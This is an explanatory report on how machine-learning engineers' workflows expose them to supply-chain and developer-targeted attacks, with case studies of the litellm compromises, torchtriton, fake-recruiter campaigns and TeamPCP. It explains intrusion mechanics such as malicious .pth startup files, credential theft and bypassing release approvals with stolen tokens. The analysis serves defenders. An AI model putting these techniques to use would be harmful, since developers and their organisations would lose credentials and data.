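# How Machine-Learning Engineers' Working Habits Expose Them to Intruders Who Target Developers

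## How machine-learning engineers work and where outside code enters

A machine-learning engineer writes and runs the programs that train models, test them and adapt them to new uses. Training produces the model's weights, a set of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Engineers write only a small part of the code they run. The rest comes from software libraries, research code and ready-trained models published online, mostly by people they have never met. All of it runs either on the engineer's workstation (the laptop or desktop they use to write code and log in to other systems) or on a GPU server (a machine with the graphics processors that do the arithmetic of training).

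Developer-targeted intrusion means getting into an organisation through the people who write its software. The intruder gets a program to run on a developer's machine, or steals the developer's login details, to gain the developer's access to source code, servers, stored data and sometimes the means of publishing software to others. A malicious software library counts, even though its maker cannot know in advance who will install it, because the people who install libraries are developers.

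### What a program may do once it runs

On an ordinary laptop or server, a program normally runs with all the rights of the user who starts it. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Introduction*, part of a manual for its version of Linux, describes this rule and the minimal protection it gives users against malicious software. The operating system checks which user is asking for a file, but not whether the program needs it. A script for trimming audio clips can therefore open the engineer's private notes and login keys. It usually cannot read other users' private files or alter the system itself, but those limits do not protect the engineer's own valuable files.

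Android phones, by contrast, give each app its own user ID, so one app cannot read another's data, according to Android's *Application Sandbox*. SELinux, an optional layer in Linux, has a similar purpose and limits programs by type as well as by user. Red Hat turns it on by default, but the default rules mainly confine system services and leave most programs that a logged-in person starts unconfined.

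Credentials are among the files an intruder would want to read on a developer's machine. A token is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove whose account it is using; a University of Virginia course guide likens it to a password for the computer. Tokens and keys are usually stored in settings files in the user's home folder or in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers add-ons for coding agents, the AI systems that edit files and run commands for an engineer. Many of these add-ons can read both the settings files and the environment variables without anyone granting them a particular key. Security researchers call this access ambient authority, and an audio script has it too.

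### One engineer's day

Ruth, an invented engineer, works on speech recognition at a company where about forty people use the GPU servers. She is competent and does nothing unusual.

Ruth starts by installing a package, a bundle of reusable code with a name and a version number. Her installer, pip, fetches it from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, along with any other packages it depends on. Volunteers maintain pip, but the packages belong to whoever uploaded them. According to pip's *Secure installs*, installation by default involves running arbitrary code from the package and includes no check against remote tampering. Some packages come ready-built and only need unpacking, but their code still runs when Ruth's program loads them. Either way, the code runs with Ruth's permissions and can use any account whose keys are on her workstation. She keeps each project's packages in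 a separate folder, which prevents version clashes but doesn't limit what the code can do.

Next, Ruth clones a recent paper's repository, which copies the project's folder of code and its history of changes to her machine. Copying the files does not normally run them. She then follows the repository's instructions to install further packages and run a setup script, written by a graduate student she has never heard of. The script has the same rights as the earlier package, so it can use the saved login that she uses to fetch her company's private code.

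The repository contains a notebook, a document that mixes text, blocks of code and the results of running them. Ruth opens it in her browser, and a program called Jupyter executes the code in the background. According to Jupyter's security documentation, opening someone else's notebook should not run any code, but once the user chooses to run the code, it may do anything. Ruth runs every block because she wants to see the charts. Anyone else who could log in to her Jupyter server could also run code as Ruth, which is why the server requires a token by default.

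The paper builds on an existing speech model, so Ruth downloads a model file from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. A model file stores weights, sometimes with code or instructions for rebuilding the model around them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that hold only weights from formats that can restore a complete model. Some files use pickle, Python's built-in storage format, which can call functions during loading. Other models come with separate Python files, which the loading software runs if the user agrees to trust them. The download uses Ruth's Hugging Face token. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, logging in by default saves a token on the user's machine that expires after a while but renews itself as long as the user keeps using it. She could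 have chosen a token limited to particular models, an option described in Hugging Face's *User access tokens*. If code that comes with the model runs, it runs under Ruth's user account and can read the token she used for the download.

After lunch Ruth logs in to a GPU server, using a private key stored on her laptop. The company's administrators maintain the server's operating system. She has a second account there, with its own home folder and access to the storage where her team keeps datasets and checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. She copies the repository to the server and installs the packages again. The student's code now runs on a machine that her colleagues also use, and it can open whatever the team shares with Ruth, though not her colleagues' private files.

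Training will take two days on four GPUs, so Ruth submits it as a job to the scheduler, the program that queues requests and assigns GPUs to them. The job may start hours later on a server she never logs in to, but it still runs under her account. It includes her training script, the paper's code, the packages and any code that came with the model. She has put her Hugging Face token in an environment variable so that the job can fetch the model. The University of Virginia guide notes that the library will then find the token automatically, but any other code in the job can also read it from that variable.

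Last, she copies some finished results from an earlier job to cloud storage. The copying tool comes from Amazon, her cloud provider, and takes its key from a file in her home folder. The tool's documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, shows such long-term keys in plain text and advises people who work with real data to log in through a central identity service instead. Ruth's key is two years old and gives access to all of her team's storage. The package she installed at nine in the morning could have read the key then, hours before she used it in the evening.

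### Exposure, compromise and harm

Every step of that day is an exposure, meaning that an intruder has a way in. Nothing in the story amounts to a compromise, which occurs when an intruder uses the way in. Harm begins when the intruder takes or changes something. People who report incidents often confuse these and count users who could have installed a bad package as victims.

A malicious release of litellm, a library for calling language models, shows the difference between exposure, compromise and harm. Someone published the release in March 2026. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, it contained a file that ran whenever Python started and sent cloud credentials to the attacker's server. Engineers were exposed if their installer would have accepted that version, and compromised if they installed it and then started Python.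 There was harm if the machine held cloud keys and the code sent them out, but there might have been none if the machine had no keys and nothing else worth taking.

The malicious code in two April releases of lightning, a library for organising training code, ran only when a program loaded the library. Someone who installed a bad version and deleted it unused had the intruder's code on disk but, by the definition here, was still only exposed. The definition depends on whether the code ran because only running code has the user's rights. A sensible security team would investigate the machine anyway.

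An intruder can do harm without stealing any weights. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that valuable techniques are also found in source code, documents, messages and devices, and that a few lines of code can be enough to convey one. Ruth's laptop holds plenty of such material. An intruder could also alter what is there, for example by changing a training script so that the next model is faulty.

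### How the work differs from web development

An ordinary web developer would recognise most of Ruth's day, because web developers also install packages from a public index, clone strangers' code and keep keys on their laptops. This is a general observation, not a survey result. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest measurement, though it compares the packages used by 52 open language models with Python software at large, not with web projects. Of the models that had a list of required packages, 75.8% included at least one version with a known flaw. Half of the flaws had stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months across Python generally. Most of these flaws are programmers' mistakes rather than code planted by an intruder, so the figures suggest poor upkeep but are weak evidence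 of how often intruders get in.

Model files are a clearer difference between the two jobs. A web developer's data files, such as images and tables, do not normally contain programs that run on opening. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, looked for custom loading code in about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories and found it in 36,697, or 1.74%. Once a user agrees to trust such code, it runs with the same privileges as any other local Python program. The percentage is small, but it counts popular and obscure repositories equally, and the paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models. It also leaves out the separate danger from pickle. Digregorio and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 88.3% of practitioners named Python as their main language, so malicious Python code can run on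 most practitioners' machines.

Shared GPU machines are also more typical of machine learning, and there is decent evidence of this for universities. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Some 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and most relied on their institution's hardware, where a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. The sample is small and came through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, but other sources are consistent with it. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or roughly one for every three people. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US workshop report, describes researchers who try a method on their own GPU workstation, then move to their department's shared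 machines and later to larger external clusters. Each move takes the same outside code to a machine with more users.

Company laboratories are harder to describe. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on the 2024 survey for its data on academic access to GPUs, and notes that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. For company laboratories, which hold most of the valuable model weights, the claim that engineers share GPU machines therefore rests on general observation.

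Engineers share GPUs largely because they are expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of one A100, a common data-centre GPU, at $19,000 in 2024. A machine with eight of them cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Few groups can give each engineer a private one. Several survey respondents complained of long waits for GPUs. One said the wait sometimes reached two or three days, and another said it was a lot longer during deadlines. An engineer who has waited that long will probably install whatever makes the job run, though the survey did not ask about that. Because the hardware is so expensive, an account that can submit jobs is also worth stealing for the computing time alone.

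The claim that machine-learning software changes unusually fast is the weakest part of the comparison. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, finds that machine-learning and data-science libraries break in distinctive ways. It reports that changed default settings in scikit-learn, a widely used library, can shift a model's accuracy by up to 77 percentage points without any error message. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites studies in which research code stopped running because the software around it had changed. These findings give engineers a reason to rebuild a project's exact set of packages before trusting its results, but they don't show that machine-learning engineers install packages more often than web developers, whose packages also change quickly.

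Liu and colleagues found that the 52 repositories had few packages in common. They counted 388 packages from outside Python's standard library, and 60.1% of all the packages they found appeared in only one repository. An engineer who moves from one paper's code to the next will therefore keep encountering unfamiliar packages. Twenty-two of the repositories had no file listing what to install, so a newcomer has to work it out from error messages.

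## Whether attackers single out machine-learning engineers

An intruder who gets onto a machine-learning engineer's laptop may not know or care what the engineer works on. An attacker who wants money can steal the engineer's cloud key and sell it, but one who wants the company's models will use the key to get further into its systems. A security team therefore needs some idea of which kind of attacker to expect.

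### Three cases and three tests

Attackers single out an engineer when they choose that person because of their machine-learning work, for instance by writing to people who train models at a particular company. They sweep an engineer up when they target developers in general, regardless of what those developers build. In a third case, which can be called the carrier case, they hide malware in an AI tool, or in something that uses an AI tool's name, because many people want such tools, including many who have never trained a model.

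An attack that starts indiscriminately can become targeted. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes how intruders tampered with the installers of DAEMON Tools, a disk-image utility, in early 2026. The intruders surveyed the infected machines and then put more capable malware only on those of strategic interest. An engineer caught by chance in such an attack could become a chosen target a few days later.

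Three tests help show whether an attacker singled out machine-learning engineers: whom the lure addresses, what the malware searches for, and what the attacker does with the access. A lure is whatever gets someone to run the code, such as a job offer or a useful-looking package. None of the tests is conclusive. A recruiter's email may mention AI only because AI jobs are attractive, and malware that collects cloud keys would suit almost any purpose. What attackers do with the access is the best evidence of their aims, but victims rarely publish it, and a thief may sell the access to a buyer with different aims.

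### Fake recruiters and poisoned packages linked to North Korea

For several years, groups linked to North Korea have posed as recruiters, typically offering a developer a job and then sending a coding test with malware in it. Naumaan and Rubio, of the security company Proofpoint, tracked one such campaign in April and May 2026 and named it UNK_DeadDrop. Over six weeks its operators sent more than 250 emails to people at almost 100 organisations, mostly in technology, education, business services and finance. Early emails used the names of companies including a pharmacy and a mortgage provider, and offered work as a "Full-Stack Engineer" or "Agent Lead Developer". Later ones asked for a code review, or for help with a project that lets AI agents make payments. Each email linked to a repository that could start the malware when opened in a code editor.

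An "agent lead" builds software on top of language models and may never train one, so even the AI lures only loosely matched the work of engineers like Ruth. All ten of the repositories that Naumaan and Rubio analysed dealt with cryptocurrency or blockchain software, and four also advertised AI. The researchers count AI engineers among the intended targets, but specifically those who work in cryptocurrency.

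The malware reflected similar priorities. On Macs and Linux machines, it first uploaded data from cryptocurrency wallets, the programs and browser add-ons that hold the keys to a person's coins, then waited five minutes before collecting passwords. The Windows version searched for 35 wallet add-ons and 18 wallet programs. Both versions also took passwords saved in the browser, which on a work laptop could easily give access to company accounts, but none of the data they targeted was specific to machine learning.

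Naumaan and Rubio think UNK_DeadDrop is very likely linked to North Korea, though this is unconfirmed. They think it may well be a more mature form of Contagious Interview, the best-known fake-interview campaign, but they track it separately because they found no direct overlap in their own data.

Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* (2026) gives better evidence that AI companies have been targeted. PurpleBravo is Recorded Future's name for a state-sponsored group that overlaps with Contagious Interview. Between August 2024 and September 2025, the firm's analysts linked 3,136 internet addresses to the group's likely targets. They also found twenty potential victim organisations, in AI, cryptocurrency, finance, IT services, marketing and software development. An internet address on the list is not a confirmed infection. The analysts also don't give a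 count for each industry, so the number of AI firms could be very small.

Recorded Future's analysts think that in several cases a candidate took the coding test on a company laptop and so gave PurpleBravo access to their current employer's systems. The employer may not have been the intended target. PurpleBravo's tools mainly look for browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, although one also searches for the settings files in which developers often keep keys. Recorded Future acknowledges that the group's main aim may be to steal cryptocurrency, but notes that many of the compromised organisations work in other fields.

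Other research on the same cluster of activity is consistent with this. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes attackers who pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency and AI firms and look for developers with wallet credentials, signing keys or access to the systems that build and release software. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Targeted Hundreds in Fake Job Interview Attacks* covers an earlier wave, in 2025, in which at least 230 people received invitations to fake cryptocurrency interviews.

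The lure that comes closest to singling out AI researchers is a fake hiring site. Validin's *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) describes a polished website that posed as an AI-powered interview tool and advertised jobs at Anthropic and eight other companies. After applicants filled in a form and tried to record a video introduction, the site showed a camera error and offered a "fix" that installed malware. Validin's chief executive told CNN that people who believe they are in a normal hiring process are far more likely to run whatever the interviewer sends.

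Most of the other eight companies were in cryptocurrency, and the dozens of invented Anthropic jobs included business development, product management and finance as well as research. Only visitors with a valid invitation code received the malware, so the operators were selecting people in some way, but nobody has published a list of who got the codes. The form asked for each applicant's current employer and GitHub profile, which would have helped the operators decide whom to pursue even if the infection failed.

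Validin argues that AI staff are worth targeting partly because their machines may give intruders access to model weights and the systems used to adapt and run models. This inference is reasonable, but Validin did not observe any theft of weights. It traced the infection only as far as a loader, a script that can fetch and start other malware, so its findings don't show what the operators meant to take.

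There is much less doubt about poisoned packages, which seem to be aimed at developers in general. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* ties four compromised packages, typo-crypto, chalk, debug and axios, to one group with medium confidence. All four come from npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and none is an AI library. Axios alone has more than 100 million downloads a week. AWS judges the motive to be financial, since a few popular packages give the group a way into thousands of organisations at once. Vanderlee and Carrera, who also attribute the axios attack to North Korea, report affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. A machine-learning engineer who installed axios to build a demo page was exposed along with everyone else who installed it. The group did single out the packages' maintainers,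 and got into debug, chalk and axios by deceiving people with the right to publish them.

### TeamPCP and other criminals

TeamPCP is the criminal group with the strongest connection to AI tools. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it appeared in late 2025 and works in a cycle. Its members plant malware in a developer tool, steal credentials from the developers who install it, and use those credentials to publish malicious versions of the tools those developers maintain. A Google analyst told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP is a community of skilled individuals rather than a structured gang, so it may not have a single motive.

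TeamPCP was behind the malicious litellm release of March 2026. The victims were bound to include engineers who work with AI, but a simpler explanation for the choice of litellm is that it usually runs within reach of valuable keys. Trend Micro found that the malware went after cloud credentials, login keys for remote servers and the secrets of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Before litellm, TeamPCP had compromised Trivy and KICS, two security scanners that also usually run within reach of valuable keys but have no particular connection to AI. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* lists Trivy and litellm side by side in its advice to victims.

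TeamPCP's recruitment also rewarded attacks on popular packages, regardless of who used them. In May someone published the source code of the group's self-spreading malware, and TeamPCP soon offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the biggest attack with it. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the score depended on the compromised packages' weekly and monthly downloads. A widely used utility would therefore score higher than a specialised library for training models.

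Vanderlee and Carrera say the group then made money from the access by selling stolen credentials or passing them to ransomware and extortion gangs it partnered with. They also saw it try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. This looks like the carrier case, since the AI software served as a way into the rest of the company.

The group's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 in total and that money and fame had never been the point, but also that he had become involved when he needed help making money from GitHub credentials. He is a suspect, so his description of his own motives deserves some scepticism. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security who has followed the group closely, attributes its attacks to a mixture of money, disruption, attention and ideology. He adds that language models now let people run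 large campaigns before they have learned to be careful, which makes it harder to conclude that they chose every target deliberately.

Australian police arrested two men on 26 August 2026. Security Affairs' *Australian Police Charge Two Over TeamPCP Credential Theft* reports that they face a total of 14 charges, covering unauthorised changes to data, possessing and supplying data for computer offences, and dealing with the proceeds of crime. The charges are allegations and would fit the theft of almost any kind of data.

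In the Australian Federal Police's press conference transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), officers said the malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. That averages about 300 megabytes per organisation, far too little for the thieves to have usually taken the weights of large models. They could still have taken a model file or two, because the total is a minimum and a few victims may account for most of it.

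Some attackers want what AI accounts can provide but have no interest in the research. A different attacker, so far unidentified, compromised litellm again in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could run. The security company Wiz recognised this as a familiar fraud, in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. In Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface*, intruders who had apparently guessed their way into an exposed litellm server used it to mine cryptocurrency, which they could have done on any other server.

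An AI product's name can be enough to lure victims. Huntress' *Inside FakeAgent* describes a fake desktop app for Anthropic's Claude that infected at least 29 organisations in two days in July. The malware checked a machine's graphics hardware before running. Huntress lists this check among the tricks for avoiding analysis, since the machines researchers use to examine malware often lack normal graphics hardware, but it could be mistaken for a search for GPU servers.

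### Whom attackers choose, and why

The Google Threat Intelligence Group makes the best case that attackers now choose AI targets deliberately. It calls AI software "a primary target" and cites litellm and malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. A machine that runs litellm may hold keys to several AI services. The group also warns that intruders could use a company's own AI systems to find and extract sensitive information. Fake recruiters also use the names of AI employers, and PurpleBravo's potential victims include AI firms. Together, these cases are hard to dismiss as chance. However, the Google group is mostly writing about software in live products, and many of the people who run those products are not machine-learning engineers.

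Publicly known attacks may also understate attackers' interest in research. Vanderlee and Carrera note that defenders usually discover malicious open-source packages quickly. The rarer cases in which intruders tampered with a vendor's own software were mostly espionage, and the intruders deliberately kept the number of victims small. A patient thief of model weights would probably prefer that quieter approach and would be less likely to be reported.

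However, researchers who analyzed the malware repeatedly found that it searched for wallets, passwords and cloud keys. Broader figures also suggest that most package attacks happen outside machine learning. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* covers more than 400 incidents from January to July 2026. Of the 311 with a confirmed package registry, 50.2% involved npm and 7.1% involved PyPI, which hosts most machine-learning libraries. These are a vendor's own counts, npm is the larger registry, and an attack on litellm counts as one incident however many people installed it. Even so, attackers with a special interest in machine learning would probably direct more of their attacks at Python.

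The two readings are partly compatible, because one concerns whom attackers choose and the other concerns why. A criminal looking for free compute has good reason to target people whose accounts can rent GPUs. There is fairly good evidence that attackers choose AI tools and AI job titles as ways in, and that most of them do it for money. There is much less evidence that they pick engineers for their research. This is only limited comfort to an AI company, because a thief who wants money can sell a stolen login to someone who wants the research.

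Better evidence on each of the three tests could help settle whether attackers single out machine-learning engineers. Naumaan and Rubio break down UNK_DeadDrop's targets by sector and country. Comparing the recipients' job titles with those of other developers at the same organisations would show whether the senders preferred people who train models. Malware that searched for checkpoints or training code before wallets would be a strong sign of interest in research. A search for Hugging Face tokens would be weaker evidence, because a thief might only want to use the account.

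The most useful evidence would be a record of what intruders did after the first login. An intruder who ignores a cloud key they could sell and goes to the training servers is probably not after quick money. Higher prices for logins at AI laboratories than for similar logins elsewhere would also be useful evidence. Australian police seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address in the TeamPCP case and had not finished reviewing it when they announced the arrests. If the data includes messages with buyers, those could show what the buyers were asking for.

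## Packages installed with pip and conda

A package's code can run at three moments, depending on how its maker built it. The timing determines whether someone who installed a malicious version but never used it was compromised or only exposed.

### Three moments when the code can run

Installation is the earliest of the three points at which a package can run code. PyPI offers packages in two forms. A source distribution is source code that pip must build on the user's machine, and the build follows the package maker's instructions, which can do anything the user can. A wheel is a ready-built archive that pip only unpacks. Engineers can tell pip to accept only wheels, which stops packages from running code during installation but not at the other two points.

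Code can also run on import, when a program loads the library. The malicious lightning releases in April and a bad version of the mistralai package in May both worked this way. Importing one part of a library doesn't necessarily load the rest. In litellm 1.82.7, one of the two bad versions from March, the malware was in the proxy, a server that passes requests on to AI providers. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that developers who never loaded the proxy were not affected.

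Finally, the code may run whenever Python starts. Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages, and at startup it reads any file there whose name ends in .pth. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". Version 1.82.8 of litellm included such a file, so the package only had to be installed for the code to run. Ruth's project folders each have their own site-packages, so a malicious .pth file in one project would not run when she worked on another.

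PyPI's *Incident Report* states that the March malware ran on install, and FutureSearch assumes it ran for each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 that it counted. Both claims are probably slightly too strong, because Python reads its startup files only when it starts, and pip was already running when it put the new file in place. The malware would normally have run only when the next Python process started. On an automated build server that usually happens within seconds, so few of those who installed 1.82.8 would have escaped, but someone who learned of the malware before starting Python again might have.

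### Packages that nobody chose

Most packages need other packages, which need others in turn. The ones an engineer didn't request by name are called indirect dependencies. A package's developers specify which versions of each dependency it can use, often as a range such as "1.80 or later", and the installer usually picks the newest version that satisfies every range. The same command can therefore install different code from one day to the next.

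FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list litellm as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) had stated requirements that allowed a malicious release. Among them, 1,388 set only a minimum version, 283 set no limit, and 383 set an upper limit too high to exclude the malicious releases. Of the remaining packages, 209 named one exact safe version and 74 had an upper limit low enough to help. The count excludes packages that depend on litellm only indirectly, so the total number of packages that could install it was larger.

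Library authors have good reason to leave version ranges open. If every library required one exact version of each dependency, two libraries that required different versions of the same dependency could not share an environment. The person who installs everything therefore has to pin the versions.

### How conda differs from pip

Many machine-learning engineers also install packages with conda, largely because it handles software in any language, including the libraries that let programs use Nvidia's GPUs.

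PyPI publishes uploads immediately and without review, and a project's maintainers normally build what they upload. Conda packages come from channels, each with its own builders. Staff at Anaconda, the company that created conda, build the packages in the default channel. Conda-forge, the largest community channel, uses recipes, which state where to fetch a project's source code and how to build it. Volunteers review new recipes, and shared servers build the packages. Anyone can also open a personal channel and publish any package there, so whether a conda package can be trusted depends on its channel.

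Conda-forge's review gives people some time to notice a problem, but reviewers mostly check the recipe. A recipe usually fetches source code the project has already published, often on PyPI, so a malicious release could pass review if the volunteer updating the recipe saw nothing odd.

Conda packages are built in advance, so installing one doesn't run a build on the user's machine. But a package can include a script that conda runs just after unpacking it, and others that run each time the user activates the environment (switches to it in a terminal). Code that runs on import or at Python startup works the same way as with pip, because Python runs it.

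Pip and conda also differ in how they choose between sources that offer a package with the same name. Conda prioritizes channels in the order the user listed them. With its strict setting, it ignores a lower channel's version of any package that a higher channel offers. The default setting lets it use the lower channel if it can't otherwise find compatible versions. Pip can also search several indexes, but it gives them equal priority and normally picks the highest version number it finds in any of them.

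Many engineers use pip and conda in the same environment. The PyTorch team, whose library underlies much of machine learning, stopped publishing to its own conda channel with version 2.6 in early 2025, and many smaller research packages exist only on PyPI. Conda's documentation advises installing as much as possible with conda first and using pip last, because pip can overwrite files that conda installed, and conda largely ignores pip's packages when it later chooses versions. Mixing the two also removes some of the protection of choosing conda channels carefully. A conda environment file can list packages for pip to fetch from PyPI. Conda's volunteers don't review these packages, so they go unchecked if a company vets its channels but doesn't restrict pip's access to PyPI.

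### Lookalikes, wrong indexes and hijacked packages

A lookalike package has a name close to a popular one, and its maker relies on someone mistyping or misremembering the popular name. PyPI says that most malware on the index arrives as new packages, many of them lookalikes, among the 700 to 800 new projects added each day. An engineer who installs one by mistake could have caught the error by checking the name.

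An engineer can type a package's name correctly and still install an attacker's package, if the attacker has registered the same name on another index. The best-known case in machine learning happened in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, the unfinished versions that its developers release daily, needed a package called torchtriton, which existed only on PyTorch's own index. Someone registered the same name on PyPI. From 25 to 30 December, people who followed PyTorch's instructions for installing the nightly build on Linux with pip got the PyPI package instead. When a program imported it, it collected login keys for remote servers and up to a thousand files from the user's home folder. The PyTorch team renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. Users of the stable releases were unaffected.

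In a hijack, an intruder publishes a new version of a genuine package, under its usual name and on its usual index. Checking the spelling therefore doesn't help. The package's good reputation is no protection either, and it is what makes the package worth hijacking. All of the 2026 cases below are hijacks.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on 19 March intruders changed existing version labels in a Trivy repository to point to malicious code. LiteLLM, the company behind litellm, ran Trivy in its automated checks. The intruders obtained a token for publishing to PyPI and used it on 24 March to upload litellm 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

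They uploaded both directly to PyPI, and neither version had a matching release in litellm's public repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out this difference between the source code and the distributed package. An engineer who had read the code on GitHub before installing would have found nothing wrong.

The malware stole credentials from the machine it ran on. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that if the malware found a Kubernetes login, it also read all of the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every server in the cluster.

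The PyPI advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, with reporting the malicious litellm release. He had not knowingly installed litellm that day. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how his code editor started an add-on that the company had mostly stopped using. The add-on depended on litellm with no fixed version, so a helper program fetched the newest one, minutes after the intruders had uploaded it. The malicious startup file launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. His laptop slowed to a crawl, with about 11,000 processes running, and then froze. The repeated launching was a bug in the malware, and without it McMahon would probably have noticed nothing.

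PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package, which blocks further installs, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then, the bad versions had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter period of about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46. PyPI's figure is the best to use because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the logs, and because Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* independently gives at least two hours.

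LiteLLM told users of its official Docker image, which bundles the proxy with its dependencies, that they were safe because the image uses fixed versions of those dependencies. The company replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and released a clean version on 30 March. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

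### What 119,000 downloads can tell us

According to PyPI, litellm normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. That comes to about 258,000 over 152 minutes. The 119,000 figure is 46% of that total, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installs were fetching whatever version was newest.

The estimate assumes that downloads from mid-morning UTC on a Tuesday normally run at the week's average hourly rate, nights and weekends included. A higher normal rate would lower the share, to about 38% using Sonatype's figure of three million downloads a day. FutureSearch's count gives a higher share. It found 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, which would be 60% of installs at a normal rate of 1,700 a minute. The share is therefore quite uncertain, but every version of the calculation suggests that at least a large minority of installs accepted new code within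 hours of its release.

This is well below the 88% of dependent packages whose version ranges allowed a bad version, but the two numbers measure different things. A range defines which versions an installer may pick, while many installs use a saved list of exact versions even when the ranges allow others.

The download count also doesn't show how many people installed the package. A participant in *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, points out that mirrors, copies of PyPI kept elsewhere, download every package automatically and sometimes repeatedly. A build server may fetch the same package dozens of times a day, while a laptop that reuses a saved copy adds nothing to the count. A download also did not necessarily infect a machine. Almost a third of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, which did nothing malicious until a program loaded the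 proxy.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's replacement for long-lived publishing tokens. PyPI gives a short-lived token only to the project's approved release process, so there is no permanent token to steal. FutureSearch had argued that this would have prevented the March attack. It did not prevent the next attack, in October, because the intruder took control of the approved process.

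*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company put a settings file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents in a public repository. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token allowed the intruder to change any of the company's repositories, and the intruder soon had the tokens of two more engineers.

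The intruder tried to get a change to the release repository approved in the normal way. The approval rules blocked it, so the intruder switched them off with the owner's token. A release usually also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the intruder could also have removed the device rule with the owner's token, though that would have been easier to notice.

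Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff noticed it shortly before 13:00, and it was off PyPI by 13:23, after an hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 while staff woke the people who could remove them. Martin reports that Wiz, Google's security company, counted about 49,000 downloads of the package.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two files in the release that ran every time Python started, whether or not the program used litellm. One stole credentials. The other left a program running in the background that repeated the theft every hour and could download more code from the intruder, so deleting the package might not have ended the intrusion. The public source code was clean, and so were the two test versions before the release. Mandava, Govindarajan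 and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, also identify Python's startup files as the means of theft.

Two pieces of advice from March no longer held in October. The official Docker image had been a safe choice in March, but the intruder's October release also went out as a Docker image. A missing GitHub release had been a warning sign in March, but LiteLLM acknowledges that in October its own process built, signed and published the malware. A signature proves which process produced a file, but not who controlled that process at the time.

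### Lightning and xinference

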